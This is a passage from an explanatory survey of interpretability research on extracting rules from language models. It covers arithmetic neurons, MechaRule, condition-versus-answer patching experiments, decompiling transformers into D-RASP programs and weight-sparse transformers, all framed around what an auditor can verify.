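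The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With only the necessary components switched on, the error was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after only about 8% to 12% of its training. The list of necessary components is also unreliable under a deliberate search for damaging combinations of the supposedly unnecessary ones. After 20 steps of this search, the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 steps its predictions were very far from the original's. The paper argues that complete robustness would not be desirable, but an auditor would still have to treat the list as approximate.

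A component also lacks the threshold that a full rule needs. It only multiplies and adds, and the MLP applies its non-linearity between one matrix and the next. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate each component's importance at each position. A person who wants the condition in words still has to read the texts where that estimate is high.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

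Even when single neurons have clear meanings, the output usually depends on many of them. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68% of cases, the token a whole MLP promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. The most detailed account of how neurons combine comes from studies of arithmetic.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it must produce the whole answer at once. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model write the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLPs were enough to produce correct answers when the researchers fixed the others at their average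 values.

To find each neuron's condition, the researchers measured its activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Some neurons respond when one of the numbers or the result falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder after division or contains certain digits, and others respond when the two numbers are equal. If a condition held for k problems, the researchers compared those problems with the k problems on which the neuron was most active, and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron's value vector promoted the correct answer. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one condition. This standard is fairly loose, since up to 40% of the problems that meet a condition can be missing from the neuron's list.

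Nikankin and colleagues give four example neurons for addition, and the sum 92 + 72 = 164 matches the patterns that three of them detect. One responds to numbers below 100, and another to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Neither promotes sensible answers, so they probably supply information to later layers. The third is in the last layer and responds to results with 6 as the tens digit, especially those ending in 64. The tokens it promotes most include 164, 163, 464 and 364. The fourth responds mainly to results between 240 and 300, so this sum should not activate it.

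In a simplified example, four rules of this kind together determine the answer. Each rule that applies adds 4 to the logits of all the numbers it names, and nothing else affects the tokens from 0 to 999.

| Rule | 164 | 163 | 174 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the result is from 150 to 180, raise those numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| If its tens digit is 6, raise numbers with that tens digit | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
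| If it ends in 4, raise numbers ending in 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| If it is from 240 to 270, raise those numbers (does not apply) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

164 is the only number that all three active rules raise, and its probability is 70%, although no single rule picks it out. Removing the tens-digit rule would leave 154, 164 and 174 tied and lower the probability of 164 to 18%. This resembles the M-of-N rules of small networks, except that the top output is the number that the most rules raise, with no fixed minimum.

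An auditor can easily check whether a result ends in 4. But the prompt contains only the two numbers to add, and the rule does not show how the network recognizes the last digit of their sum.

Ablation supports the idea that the neurons work together. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that matched one condition, accuracy on problems that met it fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Removing neurons that matched several of a problem's conditions lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number that matched unrelated conditions. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint tested.

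The rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong met the conditions of more neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. An auditor who knew the neurons' conditions but not how strongly each one supported an answer would therefore have expected the model to do better on the problems it got wrong.

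### MechaRule

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of condition by hand. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) automate more of the work with MechaRule, which they present in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*.

1. A language model compares problems that the model under study got right with ones it got wrong, and proposes conditions that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3".
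2. A program based on decision trees combines these conditions into rules that predict when the model will be right. The rules divide the problems into groups for the next step.
3. The method replaces large groups of activations with their average values. If this changes too few answers, it discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, until it reaches single activations that change about 20% of answers or more.
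4. For each of these influential activations, the tree program learns a rule that predicts on which problems replacing it will turn a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right.

The resulting rules have the form "if C, then removing this activation changes whether the answer is correct". They don't specify which answer the activation promotes. Each activation is one coordinate of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream, although Sovrano and colleagues call it a neuron. Thousands of hidden neurons can contribute to one coordinate, so no single key can serve as its detector.

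Testing activations in groups saves computation but misses some of them. In the arithmetic runs that Sovrano and colleagues checked against one-by-one ablation, the group search used only 2% to 4% as many ablations. It found 456 of the 596 activations whose removal made correct answers wrong, including all 89 of the strongest, but only 24 of the 207 whose removal corrected wrong answers.

To score the rules, Sovrano and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of changed answers that a rule predicts, FN the number it misses, FP its false alarms and TN the unchanged answers it gets right. Then

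MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Unlike with raw agreement, a rule can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. Suppose removing an activation changes 200 of 1,000 answers. A rule that correctly predicts 152 of those changes, and wrongly predicts 48 others, has an MCC of 0.70, even though it misses about a quarter of the changes and about a quarter of its predicted changes don't happen.

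Across three models and two tasks, MechaRule found 1,749 influential activations, and 399 of them had rules with an MCC of at least 0.70 on held-out problems. Only 58 reached 0.85. As a control, Sovrano and colleagues scrambled the outcomes before learning the rules in step 2, and the number that reached 0.70 fell to 124. When they grouped the problems by the model's internal activity rather than by rules, 342 activations reached 0.70, so the rules in step 2 help only a little.

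On arithmetic alone, 241 of 485 influential activations had rules that reached 0.70:

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Influential activations | With held-out MCC of at least 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

For Qwen2-7B, only 41 of the 135 activations reached 0.70 when Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored the rules on all the eligible problems. Rules usually fit the data used to select them better than new data, and they don't explain why the opposite happened here. The count of 114 may therefore depend heavily on how they divided the problems.

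A smaller experiment used HANS, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. It includes misleading pairs with overlapping words. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". Qwen2-7B was right on 61.5% of 1,024 examples. MechaRule produced rules for 29 activations, and 23 had a held-out MCC of at least 0.70. For this task, replacing activations only while the model generated its answer revealed no reliable effects, so Sovrano and colleagues had to replace them while it processed the prompt too.

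In the main experiments, 1,350 influential activations had no rule that reached 0.70. The language model may have failed to propose the right condition, or an activation may contribute to several mechanisms with different conditions. Some activations may have no specific condition. Replacing one coordinate in an early layer of Qwen2-7B made the model answer wrongly on at least 97% of the test sums it had previously answered correctly, whether or not they met the condition from step 2. Such general damage shows that the model needs the activation, but it is poor evidence that the activation implements a rule about arithmetic.

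## Whether the condition and the action are separate parts

A single neuron both detects a condition and acts on it, since whatever makes the neuron fire also makes it write its output. To follow a rule given in a prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", a model has to test the number and then choose a word, and different parts of the model might do these two jobs. If they do, an auditor could check how the model tests the condition separately from how it acts on the result. Correct answers alone don't show whether the parts are separate.

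Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used activation patching to look for separate condition and action parts. Each prompt contains the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model supplies the next word. They copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into the run on another, one layer at a time, and recorded whether the answer changed.

### Making the condition and the answer disagree

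An ordinary pair of prompts can't separate the condition from the answer. Under the rule above, 7 makes the condition true and the answer "dog", while 3 makes the condition false and the answer "cat". If patching a layer from the second prompt into the first changes the answer to "cat", that layer may carry the condition's value, "false", or it may already carry the answer, "cat".

Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore also swap the two words in the rule. This gives four prompts for each item, which they call donors, although one of them is the base prompt that receives the patches. For the numbers 7 and 3, the prompts are:

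| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Own answer | Base answer after patch, if the layer carries the condition | Base answer after patch, if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog | dog | dog |
| Changed number | above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
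| Both changed | above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The last two prompts show whether a layer carries the truth value or the answer word. When both the number and the rule change, the donor's answer is "dog", the same as the base prompt's. A layer that carries the truth value still passes "false" to the base run, which applies its own rule and answers "cat". A layer that carries the answer word passes "dog", so the base run's answer doesn't change. With the swapped-rule prompt, the answer changes only if the layer carries the answer word.

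In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, the effect of patches at layers 20 to 22 depended on the condition. Patches from the both-changed prompt flipped 97% to 100% of the answers, and patches from the swapped-rule prompt flipped none. At layer 23 the figures were 0% and 99%, so by then the stream carried the answer word.

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this on three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B) in six languages, translating everything except the numbers and the answer words. They fixed the criterion in advance: at the layer where the changed-number prompt flips the most answers, the both-changed prompt must flip at least 60% and the swapped-rule prompt at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations, 17 passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed, at 57%, but would have passed at layer 23. The criterion can pick a poor layer because the changed-number prompt alters both the condition and the answer,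 so it flips answers wherever either is present.

The two stages are more distinct in some models than in others. In Qwen3-8B, the condition is clearest at layer 23, but patches don't reliably follow the answer word until layer 30. Between those layers, patches don't consistently follow either the condition or the answer word, which suggests a gradual transition.

### What the middle layers might carry instead

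Two controls suggest that the middle layers carry the result of the test rather than the number itself, which the four prompts alone can't establish because 7 always goes with "true" and 3 with "false". Patches at the number's position have their largest effect around layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. A patch along a single learned "truth" direction produces 67% of the full effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. A more decisive test would take the number 6 from a prompt with the rule "greater than 7", where the condition is false, and patch it into the base prompt. The answer would become "cat" if the layer carries "false" and stay "dog" if it carries 6. Thavarasa and Sukumar acknowledge that they did not run such a test.

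Another ambiguity bears more directly on whether the parts are separate. Both versions of the rule put the word for "true" first, so a layer that carried "use the first word" would produce the same results as one that carried "true". But "use the first word" points to an output, so it would already be part of an executor. A rule in the opposite order, such as "output cat unless the number is greater than 5, in which case output dog", could distinguish the two possibilities.

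The pattern extends beyond "dog" and "cat". It also appeared in Gemma-3-4B with "block" and "allow", with "flag" and "approve", with two-token answers, and with a rule that sorts numbers into three ranges. The evidence for other conditions is weaker. Thavarasa and Sukumar tried thresholds of 3 and 7, membership in a set of numbers, and whether a letter is a vowel, but for these they patched only from prompts in which the condition and the answer change together. They selected layers 27 and 29 for the two new thresholds, well past the point where patches follow the answer word under the original rule.

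### The search for a reusable executor

To look for an executor, Thavarasa and Sukumar moved to the layer where patches start to follow the answer word. They used a simplified form of distributed alignment search, which learns a few directions to patch instead of replacing the whole stream. Let h be the base run's stream, h′ the donor's, and Q a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The patched stream is

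h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

which has the donor's values along those k directions and the base run's values everywhere else. Training adjusts Q, but not the model, until patches from swapped-rule prompts produce the donor's answer.

On 32 new dog/cat items, the learned subspace produced the intended answer every time in all three models, even with k = 1. Thavarasa and Sukumar then applied the same subspace to prompts with "fox" and "owl" as the answers. It flipped the answer on at most 1.3% of them.

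A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the stream represents the answers "dog", "cat", "fox" and "owl" by four perpendicular directions of length one, and a run about to give one of these answers has 10 units along that answer's direction. Let the learned direction be (dog − cat)/√2. The "dog" run has a value of 7.07 along it, and the "cat" run has −7.07. Copying the "cat" run's value into the "dog" run replaces the 10 units of "dog" with 10 units of "cat", so the answer always flips. The "fox" and "owl" runs both have a value of 0 along the learned direction, so copying the value between them changes nothing.

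The direction in this example encodes only which of two words comes next. A real executor would connect the result of the test to whatever words the rule names, so it should also work for "fox" and "owl". Without the transfer control, the direction would have passed for an executor in all three models, because it had a 100% success rate on new items. Those items had new numbers but the same answer words as in training, so they were not a sufficient test.

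In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace learned from English prompts also flipped "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts at least 97% of the time, so it depends on the answer tokens and not on the language of the rule. The subspace may represent different things in different models. In the two Gemma models, the learned directions had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.39 with the average change in the stream when the rule is swapped. That is well above chance but far from the same direction, so Thavarasa and Sukumar overstate the result when they call the flip "largely" the readout of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was at most 0.09, and the direction is specific to the pair for some other reason.

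Training a subspace on one pair of words does nothing to make it work for others. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore also trained one on "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" together, in Gemma-3-4B. It succeeded every time on both training pairs and at most 0.9% of the time on "fox"/"owl". On "flag"/"approve" it flipped 0%, 46%, 7% and 32% of answers with one, two, four and eight directions. They attribute this erratic transfer to the similar meanings of "block" and "flag", and of "allow" and "approve". Two pairs are still very few to learn something general from.

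They also searched for attention heads that handle the choice of word. Largely the same heads mattered whether the donor changed the number or swapped the rule, so they found no separate group of routing heads. But both donors change the answer word, so heads that only carry that word would give the same result.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why controls matter for attention heads as well. In one model, removing a small set of heads damaged arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, which suggested that this head helps select addition or subtraction. Copying its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But a control patch from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it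 by 1.34, so the first patch had moved general context rather than an instruction to add.

Quirke also warns that a failed transfer does not prove that nothing transferable exists. A known task vector raised one model's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Thavarasa and Sukumar's prompts always state the rule explicitly. Their negative result covers subspaces of up to eight dimensions at one site per model and groups of heads in the later layers. They did not test non-linear representations or other token positions. All three models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the conditions are simple. A rule stored in the weights rather than stated in the prompt, like those of the arithmetic neurons, could be organized differently.

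### Executors that look up a word

Research on similar tasks describes executors that a search of this kind might miss. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models learn to sort sentences under arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. Attention heads in the middle layers mark each label token with the class of the example before it, and the model can then look up the label for a new sentence by that sentence's class. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a similar last step in Llama3-70B. Early heads convert tokens to abstract variables, middle heads predict the next variable, and late heads retrieve the token it stands for.

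A lookup like this works for any words, but its output is the word itself. Patching that output also moves the word, which makes the component seem specific to one pair. The reusable part would be whatever determines where the heads attend, such as the "use the first word" pointer, which would sit in the layers that Thavarasa and Sukumar assign to the condition.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, did find a subspace that transfers. Their prompts give an object two colours, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and the subspace controls which one the model uses. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, also worked on others, such as beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on the kind of context it was trained on, average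 transfer ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across three models. But every context used the same four colours, so the experiment resembles the Tamil and Chinese tests more than the fox/owl test and doesn't show whether the subspace would work with new answer words.

In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour the model reports always did so but never changed the person. Another subspace, trained to change the person, always did so but also changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, where changing the colour also changed the person 49% of the time. An auditor who asks a model for an object's colour may therefore not learn which colour the model used to apply the rule.

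### How general the stages are

Evidence for separate stages predates these experiments. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) patched middle-layer activations from a prompt that asks for the city in a story into a prompt with a different story and question. The model then named the city in the second story. They used this method to force 18 models to process the question and retrieve the answer in separate stages. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept more than 70% of its original probability.

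In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) found a finer division in logic problems such as "A or B implies C. A is true. B is false. What is the truth value of C?" In Gemma-2-9B, separate groups of attention heads locate the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and decide the first word of the answer. Thirteen heads reproduced 94% of the model's preference for the right word, and removing any one group destroyed most of that effect. In Gemma-2-27B, however, some heads that process facts bypass the decision heads and affect the output directly. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) also traced refusal to an earlier trigger and later amplifying heads.

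*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models depend on the facts mainly in early layers, on the logical expression in middle layers and on the question in late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. The researchers analysed only pairs of problems with opposite answers, both of which the model answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered both problems correctly in 35% to 40% of pairs. Random guessing between "true" and "false" would do so in 25%, so many of the analysed pairs may be lucky guesses.

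Where a model computes the condition can depend heavily on the order of the prompt. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied prompts that ask Llama-70B to pick an item of a given type, such as a fruit, from a list. Some attention heads encode the condition "is this a fruit?" in their queries. When the researchers copied those queries into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from another list, the model picked the fruit 86% of the time. Copying the queries worked only 4% of the time for conditions about rhyme, and almost never when the question came before the list. In that order, the model mostly marks each item as a match or not while reading it, and later retrieves the marked item. An auditor who found the condition using one order could miss it in the other.

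Training data also affects whether a separate part exists. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. They swapped the internal representation of the role, A or B, and checked whether the model switched to the other pattern's answer. It did 98% of the time when any token could fill either role in training, and almost never when each token always had the same role. Both kinds of model were nearly perfect on new problems like those in training. With a small vocabulary, the two kinds behaved differently only when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, and the models that had learned fixed roles failed.

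## Recovering a whole program

Most of the rules so far describe one unit, head or feature, and a list of such rules leaves out how they combine. Suppose a transformer has learned to copy a list of different numbers, such as "14 23 6 9", one number at a time. Someone could describe its behaviour with rules like "if 23 came directly after 14 and the current token is 14, raise the logit of 23". With 150 possible numbers, there are 150 × 149 = 22,350 of these rules, differing only in the numbers. The list doesn't include a general rule that covers them all.

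The list also omits the mechanism. A transformer can do this task with two attention heads, one in an early layer that records the previous token at each position, and one in a later layer that compares the current token with those records. The later head's condition refers to what the earlier head wrote. A program can express this because it can name a result and use it in later lines. It can also replace the 22,350 rules with one instruction that works for any number: find the position whose previous token is the same as the current token, and output the token at that position.

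### A language that mirrors the transformer

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, the language has two kinds of variables, sequence operations and selectors. A sequence operation holds a value for every position in the text, and a selector specifies which positions each position reads from. An elementwise instruction computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate instruction chooses positions and combines their values, as an attention head does.

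Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, go in the opposite direction and extract programs from transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. They use their own dialect, D-RASP. A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position's number, and builds others with four operations:

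- Select gives every pair of positions a score, q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q(i) is a variable at the reading position i, k(s) is a variable at the position s that it may read from, and A is a matrix. If A is the identity matrix, the score is high when the two values are equal.
- Aggregate adds up the scores from one or more selects, applies the softmax, and averages a variable under the resulting weights.
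- An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately.
- Project turns a variable into logits.

Earlier dialects don't use the softmax. D-RASP includes it so that a program can reproduce a real model's attention, which is rarely all-or-nothing.

### Rewriting the model

Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a token part and a position part. The match between two positions is a product of two such sums, so it splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one select line, and its matrix comes directly from the model's weights. The head's output also splits into a weighted average of tokens and a weighted average of positions. These averages are two new variables, which later layers can read along with the original two.

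Friedman and colleagues expanded attention into pairs of autoencoder features in much the same way, but had to leave out the autoencoder's error. D-RASP variables have no error term, because they start from tokens and positions instead of learned features.

The drawback is that the program becomes very long as layers are added. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten if the program also handles each of the MLP's inputs separately, so two initial variables become 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables it can read, so the number of lines grows with the square of the number of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer model translates to 56 lines and a four-layer model to 16,201,616. Sixteen million of those are select lines in the last layer (2,000²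 pairs for each of four heads). By the same formula, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

The translation is exact only under an assumption about layer normalization, which many analyses set aside. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Because the standard deviation differs from one input to the next, dividing by it would prevent the stream from splitting neatly into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed number can replace the standard deviation without noticeably changing the model's answers. They learn that number for each model and test this assumption. It is plausible partly because other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work almost as well without layer normalization.

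### Cutting the program down

The next step removes every part that has little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection, and a closed gate replaces what passes through with a constant. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the output close to the original model's with as few open gates as possible. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first removes connections between whole heads and MLPs. It then expands only the remaining connections into separate paths, removes some of those paths, and finally removes individual select terms.

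Both translations for the most-frequent-letter task shrink to the same three lines. The program averages all the tokens so far, which gives each letter's share of the text. It then multiplies the shares by a large constant to get logits, ignoring special markers, and applies the softmax. For "o b r o", the share of "o" is twice that of "b" or "r", so the answer is "o".

Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties on size and keep the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree at every position where the model has to answer. This standard is strict for tasks with long outputs. If disagreements were independent, a program would need to agree on about 99.8% of individual tokens to match 90% of 50-token outputs. The standard is much looser for the task of finding the most frequent letter,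 which has a one-token answer.

The last step tries to make the remaining matrices readable by replacing each one with a named primitive from a small library, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before query". It keeps the replacement if the program still matches well enough. A similar library covers common MLP functions, such as turning a mixture into its largest element. Only 34% of select operations, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations in the published programs have a primitive. The others remain as numerical matrices or functions that a person has to interpret from plots. Two published programs end up below the 90% threshold after this step, at 80% and 86%.

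### The copying program, line by line

The program for copying a list of different numbers came from a model with two layers and one head in each. All of its operations have primitives:

1. Select, for each position, the position directly before it.
2. Aggregate the tokens there. Call the result a₁, the previous token.
3. Select the positions where a₁ equals the current token. If the current token is a special marker, select the positions where a₁ is the start marker instead.
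4. Aggregate the tokens at those positions. Call the result a₂.
5. Give each number a logit proportional to its share of a₂, and ignore special markers.
6. Add a small constant that favours the end marker.
7. Apply the softmax.

In the following example, the input is a start marker, the numbers 14, 23, 6 and 9, and a separator. The model then writes the copy.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
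|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| a₁ | start | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| a₂ | – | – | – | – | – | half start, half 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
| Next token | – | – | – | – | – | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | end |

The start marker has nothing before it, so it can only read itself. At the separator, line 3 therefore selects positions 0 and 1, and a₂ is a mixture of the start marker and 14. Line 5 ignores the marker, so the answer is 14. At position 6 the current token is 14, and the only position with a₁ = 14 is position 2, which holds 23. At position 9, the token that followed the number 9 in the input is the separator. No number gets a logit, so the small constant from line 6 is enough to end the copy.

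Lines 1 and 2 produce the information that the condition needs, line 3 tests the condition, and lines 4 and 5 carry out the action. The program also shows a limit that would be hard to find in a list of 22,350 rules. On the input "14 23 14 9", two positions have a₁ = 14, so the program is tied between 23 and 9. The training task never repeats a number, so accuracy on that task can't reveal the problem.

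The program's reported scores are puzzling. It copies correctly on 100% of test inputs but matches the model on only 94%, although the model is correct on at least 99% at every length tested. If both are nearly always right, they should agree more often than that, and the paper doesn't explain why they don't.

Other programs depend more on human interpretation. One recognizes brackets nested up to four deep and predicts which symbols may come next. It averages all the tokens so far and passes the result to an MLP that has no matching primitive. From sample inputs, Huang and colleagues infer that the MLP follows three rules:

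- If fewer than four brackets are open, allow an opening bracket.
- If at least one bracket is open, allow a closing bracket.
- If no bracket is open, allow the end marker.

An average gives each token's share of the text rather than its count, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share gives the length of the text. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 50% for opening brackets, 25% for closing brackets and 25% for the start marker. Subtracting the closing share from the opening share and dividing by the start marker's share gives 1, the number of brackets still open.

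### Which models yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model stayed accurate on the longer inputs. In the main comparison, the method decompiled every model that stayed accurate on them and no others. Models for 14 of 17 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a pattern, such as nested brackets) also generalized to longer inputs. The method decompiled nine of these 14 models and none of the other three.

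Earlier theoretical work had suggested this pattern. If a short RASP program solves a task, it works at every length, so a transformer that learns it should handle inputs longer than those in training. The experiments support this explanation, but their measure of success also favours it. A program had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if the model broke down after 50, the program had to reproduce the breakdown. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor at the longest lengths. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. They still could not decompile the other three, so near-perfect performance on familiar lengths doesn't guarantee that a short program exists.

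The method itself can also cause the failure. In all five formal languages where a model generalized but the method failed, the fixed replacement for layer normalization changed the model's answers too much. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not up to three deep, although the model for that language was 100% accurate at every length. An auditor who gets no program therefore can't conclude that the model follows no simple rule.

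Training ten models per task, which differed only in their random starting point, produced some exceptions to the main pattern:

| Task | Decompiled | Generalized to longer inputs | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Same, for three interleaved strings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
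| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy in reverse | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, seven different circuits correspond to one program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step. This helps an auditor compare models after retraining, since a changed program is more likely than a changed circuit to reflect a real change in method. But models can also solve the same task with different programs. One model that copied lists without repeated pairs initially matched the last two tokens by adding the scores of two separate comparisons. After further training, it instead used an MLP to combine three tokens at a time into a single variable, with nearly the same accuracy.

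### Doubts about language models

The largest models in these experiments have four layers, and each performs a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training data involve so much grammar and world knowledge. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, but leave this for future work. Their best evidence is that researchers have found induction heads, which are pairs of heads that work like the copying program, in real language models.

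Some tasks may have no short program. An exact translation of the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied could be as long as the list of neurons involved. Huang and colleagues also expect no short program for a model that relies on heuristics.

Vocabulary size is another obstacle. A matrix that compares tokens has one entry for every pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of 150 numbers, that is 22,500 entries, and a person can see the pattern in a plot. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would require 2.5 billion entries. A primitive such as "key equals query" stays short at any vocabulary size, but most of the matrices in the published programs had no primitive even with small vocabularies.

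### Training models to be readable

A model can also be restricted during training so that its circuits are easier to read. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) is an early example, in which a script converts modified transformers into code after training. Each variable in these models takes one of a few discrete values, and each head's output is stored separately instead of being added to a shared sum. Huang and colleagues separate variables in a similar way, but in ordinary transformers that have already been trained. Code from a restricted model can also be hard to understand. For example, one MLP became the rule "if the count is 0 or 1, return 4; otherwise return 0", where 4 is an arbitrary label whose meaning depends on later lines.

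A more recent approach keeps the transformer's usual design but removes most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

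Gao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

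In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or single channels of the stream or of an attention head, and nine edges, which are individual weights. It can be written as four rules:

1. If a token is an opening parenthesis with a single or double quotation mark, activate the quote detector at that position.
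2. If the mark is double, make the quote type positive; if it is single, make it negative.
3. At the position where the string should end, attend to positions where the quote detector is active, and copy the quote type from there.
4. If the copied type is positive, raise the logit of the double closing mark; if it is negative, raise that of the single one.

Rules 1 and 2 describe two neurons in the first MLP. Rule 3 describes a head in a later layer, which uses the quote detector to determine where it reads and copies the quote type from there. The rules could be tested on a text that contains both kinds of opening mark. If the detector responds equally to each, the head would copy a positive and a negative type value, which cancel out. Gao and colleagues claim only that the mechanism explains the model's behaviour on their task. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41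 edges in total, and the four rules don't cover what 32 of them do.

In another case, Gao and colleagues did use the mechanism to predict a failure. Their model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on the average of an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Unlike the four-deep bracket program, the circuit doesn't correct for the length of the text, so the average falls as the list gets longer. They predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, even with all its parts intact. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

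This circuit is much less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the short description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

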